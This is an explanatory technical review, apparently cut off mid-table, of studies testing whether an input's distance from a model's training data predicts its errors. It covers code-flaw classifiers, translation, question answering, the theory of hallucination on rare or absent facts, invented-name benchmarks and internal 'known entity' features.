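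The researchers also tested whether distances from one model can predict another's errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the same pairs and sorted its answers by distances computed with the original CodeBERT. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest. Ranking its errors by distance gave an AUROC of 0.556. Its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so it was overconfident by about 13 percentage points on the nearest code and 24 on the farthest.

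This suggests that distance can reveal a loss of reliability that doesn't appear in a model's average confidence. It doesn't show that distance identifies individual errors better than confidence does, because Qwen may still have been less confident about its wrong answers than its right ones within each group.

The study's setup favours distance, because the classifiers learned their task from the same texts that served as the reference set. However, the researchers chose the layer and distance formula that best separated familiar from unfamiliar code, and another choice might have ranked errors better.

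### The farthest code was not always the hardest

The average distance was about 0.49 for the familiar test code and 0.65 for both new repair patterns and unseen projects. Code with flaws disclosed in 2024 was the farthest, at 0.705, yet the CodeBERT classifier was right on 57.4% of it and only 51.7% of the code from unseen projects. These accuracies come from about 120 and 150 pairs, respectively, so the difference could partly be chance. Still, accuracy was not lower on the more distant 2024 code, contrary to the assumption that it falls with distance.

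On unseen projects, the classifier labelled both the flawed and the repaired function correctly in only 18.9% of pairs, below the 25% that independent coin tosses would give. With an accuracy of 51.7%, this rate implies that about 66% of pairs received the same label twice and only about 15% had their labels reversed, so the classifier usually treated the two versions as the same. This is a simpler explanation than that of Ievtushenko and colleagues, who interpret the result as systematic misclassification of the repair.

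The researchers conclude that high distance is a necessary but not sufficient condition for severe degradation. Their own results by type of flaw count against the "necessary" part:

| Type of flaw | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| Memory-buffer errors in general | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| Use after free | 0.566 | 54.2% |
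| Buffer copy without a size check | 0.595 | 67.1% |
| Double free | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| NULL pointer dereference | 0.659 | 60.0% |

"Use after free" means a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The classifier was worst at this type, although its average distance was moderate and the training set contained 1,636 examples of it. It did better on NULL pointer errors, which were the farthest away. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that use-after-free flaws depend on how a program handles memory over time, which is hard to infer from a short extract.

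The claim may still hold in a narrower form. "Degradation" could mean a fall in accuracy compared with familiar code of the same type, and use-after-free flaws may be hard to detect even in familiar code. Errors could also be concentrated among the farthest examples of each type, which the averages would not show. But someone deciding when a system should abstain needs to know where its answers are wrong, whatever the reason. A distance cut-off that let through most out-of-bounds reads would probably also let through most use-after-free code, and the classifier is wrong on almost half of that code.

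The labels of the nearby examples also matter. The researchers ranked the repaired functions by how much closer they lay to flawed training examples than to repaired ones. The classifier misclassified 9.4% of the functions as flawed in the lowest tenth of this ranking and 58.8% in the highest tenth. An input can therefore be near the training data and still get a wrong answer because its neighbours have a different label from the correct one. A plain distance score can't detect this because it ignores the neighbours' labels.

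### Distance from a whole pretraining corpus

The code classifiers learned their task from a few thousand labelled pairs. A general-purpose language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, so a closer test of the assumption would measure distance from the pretraining data. Yauney and colleagues did this in 2023 with two large text collections, C4 and the Pile. For each benchmark question, they searched the entire collection for the document with the most similar embedding.

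The study tested three models on multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult problems. Pythia was trained on the Pile and T5 on C4. Flan-T5 is T5 trained further on more than 1,800 tasks. If similarity makes a task easier, models should be more accurate on tasks with closer matches in the training corpus. With no worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between accuracy and the average cosine similarity of a task's inputs to their nearest documents was 0.08 for Pythia and −0.10 for T5. For Flan-T5, it was 0.14 without examples and −0.13 with two. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and averaging over the 1,000 nearest documents instead of using only the nearest made little difference.

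These comparisons between tasks are weak evidence by themselves. The published significance levels imply that there were only about 16 tasks, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably, and tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to similarity. Yauney and colleagues therefore also tested the assumption more directly, by comparing questions within each task. In every task they examined, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to their nearest document than the ones it got wrong.

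They also fine-tuned a T5 model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found no correlation between its accuracy and the test questions' similarity to either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning data. The result for fine-tuning data seems to conflict with the code study, in which accuracy fell with distance from that data. The results probably differ because the GLUE test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, whereas more than half of the test code was deliberately unfamiliar. Distance likewise predicted the quality of summaries across sources but hardly at all within a single source.

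Similarity did predict performance when Yauney and colleagues changed the language and kept the task the same. They translated a task of sorting forum posts by topic from English into several other languages and compared each version's token frequencies with those of the Pile, which is mostly English. Pythia did best in English, the most similar version. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall as the translated share grew. Their measure could not rank the other languages finely, since all of them were very unlike the Pile. Because it used token frequencies, the result also doesn't show that embedding distance would have worked as well.

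Switching to a very different language can affect whether a model understands a question. Once the model understands it, similarity to the training data is a much weaker predictor of whether it can answer. On the before-or-after-noon task, accuracy was at chance in English and in every translation, even though the English questions were by far the most similar to the training data.

Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the link between similarity and performance. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and similarity might matter more above some size. They also point out that an effect of similarity can't be detected in a model that gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so their results are best treated as evidence about an earlier generation of models.

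One of their weaker findings suggests the choice of measure may matter too. For Flan-T5, the most accurate of the three models, accuracy correlated at −0.67 and −0.64 with a measure of how much the two-token sequences in a task differ from those in the corpus. The model tended to do better on tasks with more familiar phrasing. Neither correlation remained significant after a correction for the 30 correlations tested, but both were much stronger than any of the embedding results for similarity to the nearest documents.

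### Distance and the quality of written answers

A model that writes its answers can fail in more ways than a classifier, and there is no fixed set of answers among which it could guess. Ren and colleagues tested this kind of output with an English–French translation model as well as the summariser. They measured how well relative Mahalanobis distance separated each test set from held-out text of the kind used in training, and they scored the translations with an automatic measure of quality:

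| Test set | AUROC for separating it from held-out text | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out text | – | 0.674 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.863 | 0.671 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.866 | 0.664 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| IT texts | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 |
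| Film and television subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

The four sets with the worst translations were also the easiest to separate by distance, which supports using distance to warn of unfamiliar sources. But distance also separated the three news-related sets fairly well, although the model translated them about as well as the held-out text or better. A system that declined them for being unfamiliar would have produced many false alarms. The legal texts, whose vocabulary overlapped heavily with the training data, had the best translations and tended to be nearer than the held-out text. Quality scores depend on the reference translations, so small differences between sets mean little.

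Within each set, distance predicted translation quality poorly. The correlation between nearness and quality ranged from −0.071 for the Koran to 0.197 for the legal texts. Perplexity, a simpler signal that measures how improbable the output is under the model's own probabilities, predicted quality better than distance in every set. Lower perplexity went with better translations, with correlations from 0.222 to 0.389.

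The summariser's perplexity had a correlation with human ratings of 0.256 on BBC articles, but only 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on chat dialogues. Distance can partly make up for this weakness. For example, the model sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", including one about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police. That sentence is unlike a BBC summary, so its embedding can be far from those of the reference summaries even if the model assigns the words a high probability.

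Ren and colleagues measured the distance of the output as well as the input. Within the three unfamiliar sources, nearness of the summary correlated with quality at 0.177, 0.214 and 0.314, compared with −0.033, 0.017 and 0.133 for nearness of the article. Output distance was thus more informative about quality, but it is a measure of the answer, not of whether the prompt was unfamiliar. A system that relies on it has to write an answer before it can decide to abstain.

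Combining perplexity and output distance worked better than using either one. The researchers converted both to percentile ranks and added them, which raised the correlation with human ratings over all four sources from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.415. Using a linear regression to weight the signals, trained on automatic quality scores for 10% of the data, helped little and raised the correlation only to 0.422. In translation, the regression reached 0.352 over all the sets, slightly below the 0.361 from simply adding perplexity and input distance.

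### Distance on question answering

Vashurin and colleagues tested distance scores on questions with short factual answers, which are closer to the use this assumption is meant to support. Their benchmark includes trivia, questions about a conversation, multiple-choice exam questions, school mathematics problems, translation and summarisation. They used Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Stable LM 2, and fitted the distance scores to 1,000 training examples from each dataset, so the test questions came from the same source as the reference set.

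They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio. A system discards the answers with the worst scores first, and the researchers track the average quality of the answers that remain. The ratio compares the resulting gain over random discarding with the gain from a perfect ordering:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Each area is the area under the curve that plots average quality against the share of answers discarded. The ratio is 1 for a perfect score and about 0 for a useless one. A negative ratio means that discarding answers at random would have worked better.

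Most of the distance-based scores did poorly on every task. Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the results by the length of the output. Outputs of up to 24 characters must come almost entirely from question answering, because the reference translations and summaries average more than 30 tokens. For these short outputs, the ratios were:

| Score | 1–2 characters | 3–6 characters | 7–24 characters |
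|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hybrid of probability and Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer was far more useful than either distance. For answers of 7 to 24 characters, discarding those with the largest Mahalanobis distance left a worse set than discarding answers at random. Pooling may explain part of this result, since each length group mixes datasets with their own reference sets and levels of difficulty. It can't explain the whole failure, because most distance scores also did poorly on the separate tasks.

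The hybrid score was among the best methods for question answering overall and the best on the mathematics problems with Stable LM. For short answers, however, it was worse than probability alone in all three groups. Including distance seems to have helped on the mathematics problems but hurt on short factual answers.

Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about prompts far from the reference data. The embeddings average over the tokens the model generates, so the distances measure how unusual the answer is, much like the output distance for summaries. The reference set and the test questions also come from the same dataset, so few of the questions can have been very far away. The results are still informative about near prompts. The models had not learned their facts from the 1,000 reference examples, and a trivia question resembles other trivia questions whether or not the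 model knows its answer.

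## Why can an ordinary-looking question ask for a fact the model lacks?

The question "When was X born?" shows how a near prompt can ask for something the model does not know. If X is Albert Einstein, the training data contains the answer many times. If X is the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, it may contain the answer once or not at all. If X is Torvald Quennick, a name made up for this example, there is no answer. All three questions would probably be near a reference set of questions about people's lives, because only the name differs.

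The middle case is a question about Kalai's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them even in the right season.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can work out some facts from a rule, even if no training text states them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the example that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. But no rule gives a person's birthday from their name, and Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. Learning a million birthdays makes a model no better able to answer a question about another person's birthday, however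 closely that question resembles the million others.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument with five assumptions:

- Each question has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 days of the year. The right one is a random choice from that set, independent of the right answers to all other questions.
- The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with its right answer or with "I don't know". It contains no errors.
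- There is only one way to write each fact.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data.
- The model is calibrated, which here means roughly that it makes confident statements about as often as the training text does.

The argument starts with the "missing mass" M, the probability that the next question is one that the training data never answers. Nobody can observe M directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose we remove one training example at random and treat it as a new question. The remaining data lacks its answer exactly when that answer appeared only once. The chance of this is the singleton rate:

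sr = (number of questions answered exactly once) / N ≈ M

Now suppose a user asks about a birthday that the training data lacks. The right date is independent of everything the model has seen, so we can imagine someone drawing it by lot after training has finished. Whatever date the model gives, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model answers every question, its error rate is therefore at least about

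M · 364/365 ≈ sr

These errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. A model with a perfect memory could correctly answer questions about birthdays that appear once, which only help to estimate how many are missing.

A model could avoid the errors by declining to answer, so the full proof has to deal with abstention. Kalai and colleagues do this by turning the language model into a classifier that judges whether an answer is valid. It accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers (364 for a birthday). They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. On an unseen birthday its expected error rate is exactly one half, whatever probabilities the model gives to the dates, because nothing distinguishes the true date from the others. They then prove that

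error rate of the model ≥ 2 · (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers, here the right date and "I don't know". The classifier's errors on unseen birthdays contribute M/2, and doubling this gives M again.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that the classifier would accept and the share of the model's own output that it would accept. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large if the training text usually gives answers. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

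The error floor therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Further training can teach a model to decline, although many benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses. Simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, support both parts of this account. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. When they deliberately made the model miscalibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

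### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.2, so we should expect a calibrated model to get about 20% of new birthday questions wrong.

The 10,000 are statements, not people. If the data instead covered 10,000 people, with 2,000 appearing once and 8,000 appearing five times each, N would be 42,000 and the singleton rate would be only 4.8%.

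The 20% is also an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. The complete theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and includes an allowance for chance:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With N = 10,000, the allowance is about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the allowance shrinks to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is 18% minus δ. The estimate of the missing mass is much more precise than this formula implies. If none of the 10,000 examples is an "I don't know", the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true value with 99% confidence.

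These errors can all occur on familiar prompts. The test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so there is no shift for a distance score to detect. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be unlikely in the training data and may lead some models to a wrong answer.

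Suppose an operator runs a distance test on 10,000 new birthday questions, 2,000 of them about people whose birthdays the training data lacks. The cut-off is set in the usual way, so that 95% of questions from the training distribution count as near. If distance is unrelated to whether a birthday appears in the data, the test flags 500 questions, and the model can't answer about 100 of these. If the model has memorised every birthday it saw, the other 400 are false alarms. The test fails to flag the remaining 1,900 questions about birthdays the data lacks.

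Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays, and the estimate falls if a model can partly infer the answer. For example, a man born in Amsterdam probably speaks Dutch. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to unseen claims that the training data makes plausible but not certain. If such a claim is true with probability γ, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) true claims for every false one. When γ = 0.8, that ratio is four to one, so a missing mass of 20% leads to errors on about 4% of questions.

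For birthdays, hints would have to be very strong to matter. Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker assumption, which *Innovation* (2026) restates: an unseen claim can be up to r times as likely as average to be true. Even if a name made one date ten times as likely as average, a model guessing that date would be right only 2.7% of the time.

### Facts that appear too rarely

In the theory, a model can remember a fact it has seen once. Real models often don't, so they also make errors on facts that are in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They found correlational and causal evidence that accuracy rises with that count. At about the same time, Mallen and colleagues found that models answering from memory were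 reliable only for popular subjects.

Most subjects are not popular. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its training data, includes a pretraining corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which hyperlinks identify the people, places and things mentioned. About 4.3 million of these have at least one hyperlink. Of those, roughly 23% have exactly one, another 51% have between two and ten, and 0.3% have more than 1,000. These figures show that many subjects have little text to learn from, though they aren't singleton rates, since a subject can appear without a link and a single mention can state several facts.

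A larger and more recent study used the same prompt for common and rare topics. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and changed only the topic. An automated checker compared each reference with scholarly databases, and the score, from 0 to 1, also took account of relevance. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

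score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the size of the model and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a model scores 0.5 on a topic, its predicted score on a topic with ten times as many works is 0.61. A model ten times larger has a predicted score of 0.81 on the original topic. Together, P and S account for 60% of the variation in scores.

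The best of the 38 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This contrast overstates how much frequency mattered for that model. Across all 24 topics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of works, while the median correlation for the 38 models was 0.55. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since most of its references were right whatever the topic. The rural topic is also harder regardless of memory, because a model asked for ten references has only 32 works to choose from.

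Smith and colleagues' analysis of citations is less open to that objection. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled correctly had a median of 806, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. The study is observational, and the researchers could not inspect the training data of any model they tested.

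How often the training data uses a name also matters. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-12B was more accurate on questions whose subject appeared more often in its training data, and on questions that used a more frequent form of the subject's name. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the subject than with the frequency of the name.

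These results concern how often the data covers a topic or subject, which a distance score doesn't measure. A question about an obscure footballer can be very close to thousands of questions about famous ones, so the nearest-neighbour formula can give it a small distance even if the data mentions that player only once.

### Facts newer than the training data

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists time-dependent facts among those that models still get wrong despite the gains from scale. The clearest case is an event after the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. "Who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2019?" and the same question about 2035 differ only in the year. Both questions are close to the many years of sports results in the training data, but no model trained before 2035 can know the answer to the second.

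When a question contains a date, the system can compare it with the training cutoff, which is simpler and more reliable than measuring distance. This doesn't work for a question such as "Which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics?", which contains no date. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. Its answer, "Tokyo", is correct if a user asks that month but wrong by September, after the Paris Games. The prompt, its embedding and the reference set are unchanged, so the distance is the same on both dates.

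The official cutoff is also only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics and the inauguration of a US president. No model gave answers that all pointed to about the same year, as they should have if its knowledge ended at one date for every subject.

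A model can also lack knowledge of an event dated before its cutoff. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives instructions for producing training examples that distinguish such events from those dated after the cutoff. The examples ask about invented events, for a model with a stated cutoff of December 2035. If the event is dated 2030 to 2035, the preferred response says that the knowledge base has no record of it. If the event is dated 2036 or later, the preferred response says that it comes after the cutoff. A distance score can't supply either reason, but the difference matters to a user, who might reasonably doubt that the earlier event happened but can't conclude anything about the later one.

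### Names that refer to nothing

Many real facts are also absent from the training data because nobody published them. These facts are hard to collect, since researchers would need to know the answer and also show that the data lacks it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about invented names, because any specific information a model gives about them is false.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such names from real ones. To make a technical term, they replaced half the words of an existing term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". To name an event, place or creative work, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched a corpus of more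 than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded every name that appeared in it. They also left out names likely to refer to people.

Jung and Gonen asked six models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. A further model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing doubt or pointing out a problem with the question. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not:

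| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

The rate averaged 16.2% across the six models for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it was. The second kind of question presupposes that there is something to describe. The models have equally little information about an invented name in both cases, so the wording affects whether their answers make that clear.

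The differences between models are even larger. Gemma 3 treated the invented names as real in 73.3% of its responses and Llama 3.1 in 7.3%. If an operator measures distance with a separate embedding model, each prompt gets the same score whichever of the six models answers it, so the operator can't tell from the score which models will invent an answer.

All six models are small, but larger models did not reliably do better. When asked what a subset of the technical terms meant, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version described 50.9% of them as if they were real, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable Google model from 2025, did so for 35.0%. Newer models may do better, and Jung and Gonen note that a web search often helps a system abstain on these names.

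Jung and Gonen also compared the invented names with real ones. They classed a real name as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the corpus and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, the abstention rate for invented names correlated more strongly with the rate for rare names (0.755) than with the rate for common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented names can substitute for rare ones in research on how models behave at the limits of their knowledge.

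This is reasonable for finding out which models and questions lead to more abstention. But a correlation doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both kinds of name. It also doesn't measure correctness, since a model that answers a question about a rare but real term may be right.

Jung and Gonen did not measure embedding distance, so their results don't show how many of these questions a distance test would miss. It might flag some of the invented names because they look odd, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". Two human raters found no clear difference in plausibility between a sample of the invented names and rare real ones, although they rated the invented events and works as less specific. The sample included only 22 real names, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

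### Could a finer embedding separate them?

These misses result partly from a crude embedding. A finer one might put questions about Einstein close to the reference set and questions about Torvald Quennick far from it. A model's internal activations carry some signal of whether a name is known or invented, and even a simple count of how often a name appears can help to tell Einstein from Quennick. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) examines whether the number of times a sequence of words appears in the pretraining corpus can predict hallucination.

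But a model can recognise a person's name and still lack the fact a question asks for. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A corpus can mention a researcher hundreds of times without including his birthday, or include his birthday but not his dissertation. For distance to track what the model does not know, the embedding would have to separate questions about the same person according to which facts the data contains. For the Olympics question, it would also have to change with the date the user asks.

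The measure of distance would also have to depend on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and its 405-billion-parameter version differ in which papers they can recall, so the same question should sometimes count as near for the larger model and far for the smaller one. A perfect index of the training data would not be enough, because it would show what a model could have learned and not what it retained.

These requirements conflict with the reason for using an embedding, which is to place texts with similar meanings close together. Suppose two sisters come from the same village, and only one has a published obituary that gives her birthday. The questions about their birthdays mean almost the same thing, but the finer embedding would have to place them far apart. It would have to separate such questions for millions of people, with no pattern to determine which go on which side.

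The embedding network would therefore need to record which individual facts the model has learned. A record that identifies every member of a large set, with a 1% false positive rate for everything else, needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per member. A birthday without the year takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. At that error rate, recording which birthdays the model has learned would take more than three quarters as much memory as storing the dates.

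Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse this kind of record by treating the memorisation of random facts as a test of whether a claim belongs to the set of true ones. They assume that true claims are rare among plausible ones and that memory is limited. In this idealised setting, the most efficient use of memory gives high confidence to some false claims, even with perfect data and optimal training. An embedding network that kept such a record in limited memory would face the same constraint and would still place some questions with unknown answers near the reference set.

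## Does recognising a subject mean knowing the facts about it?

Questions about Albert Einstein and the invented Torvald Quennick can be equally near a reference set, but Einstein's name activates a great deal that the model learned in training, while Quennick's activates very little. If researchers can detect this difference before the model answers, a system could decline questions about subjects the model doesn't recognise. This is the strongest form of the familiarity idea because it uses the model's internal response to the name.

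Such a signal needs no reference set and doesn't compare the prompt with other texts, so it is not a distance from the training data. Studies of these signals can therefore test whether familiarity tracks knowledge, but not how well the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour formula works. Still, if a model can recognise a subject and lack the fact in question, distance, which is a cruder measure of familiarity, is unlikely to track knowledge any better.

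### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for recognition signals in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. At each token and layer, a model has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates this list as a sum of a few patterns from a much larger stock:

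x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the hidden state, each pattern d is a "feature", each a is its strength, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. The active features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for several attributes of each. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the same share for unknown names, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types to find ones that work for any kind of subject.

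The best features generalise across types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The top unknown-entity feature is active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, and on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The last three differ from famous names by a letter or a word, so a text embedding might well place them near the originals. The unknown-entity features were also active more often, and the known-entity features less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

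The features affect how the model processes the question. Attention moves information between tokens in a language model, and some of its units copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These units give more weight to a known name than to an unknown one. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised the unknown-entity feature, the units gave less weight even to known names, and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every question.

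This is good evidence that models distinguish names they can recall something about from names they can't. It is weaker evidence that they recognise which particular facts they know. If the researchers test four attributes of a film and the model gets two right, the film counts as known even though the model gets the other two wrong. Discarding subjects with one right answer also removes some of the hardest cases. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have guessed some attributes, or may know a subject but fail on the attributes they chose.

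They searched for a different feature to predict errors. They took a chat model's hidden state at the end of each question and compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong, leaving out those it declined to answer. In a small Gemma chat model, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about missing information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The AUROC may partly reflect familiarity, because the test included both subjects the model recognised and subjects it didn't.

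### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Researchers at Anthropic built an approximate copy of the model out of interpretable features and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then changed the corresponding features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the copy predicted.

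When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that any prompt in chat format activates. A second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, increases their activity. The model therefore declines by default, and something has to suppress the "can't answer" features before it can answer.

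When the prompt asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

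The mechanism can fail if the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. The researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model responded that it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active and inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed those active features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

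The "known answer" features therefore don't establish that the model has the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may only be making a plausible guess about what it knows, based on the names in the question. But these features were weaker on the Karpathy prompt than on the Jordan one. A monitor that let the model answer only when the features were strong might have caught the error, though one example can't show how many correct answers it would also block.

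The account is also incomplete. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are ones where it worked. The model did not decline the Jordan question when the researchers activated the unfamiliar-name features, although the account predicts that it would. Many interventions had an interesting effect only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

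### Famous athletes and false details

A few examples can show that recognition and knowledge sometimes occur separately, but not how often. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both for the same names in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Brzezinka asked each model who the person was or what the place was, and requested a one-sentence answer.

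The main signal is how concentrated the model's activity is at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. If the activations in a layer are a₁ to aₙ, each neuron's share of the activity and the overall concentration are

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

IPR = p₁² + … + pₙ²

With four equally active neurons, each share is 0.25 and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is also 0.25. If the activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and three times 0.083, and the IPR rises to 0.58. A second measure, entropy, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and is high when activity is spread evenly. Neither measure uses labelled examples, although Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer and measure for each model.

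Choosing the best of many layers inflates the results, because that layer will score well partly by luck. Brzezinka therefore shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the search each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the best AUROC was no higher than about 0.70 to 0.72. A result has to exceed this level, rather than 0.5, to count as evidence.

The real results exceed it easily. Famous and invented names separated with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all four groups and at every model size. A probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.99 to 1.00. For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade the answers about famous ones. An athlete counts as fully correct only if all five answers pass:

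| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
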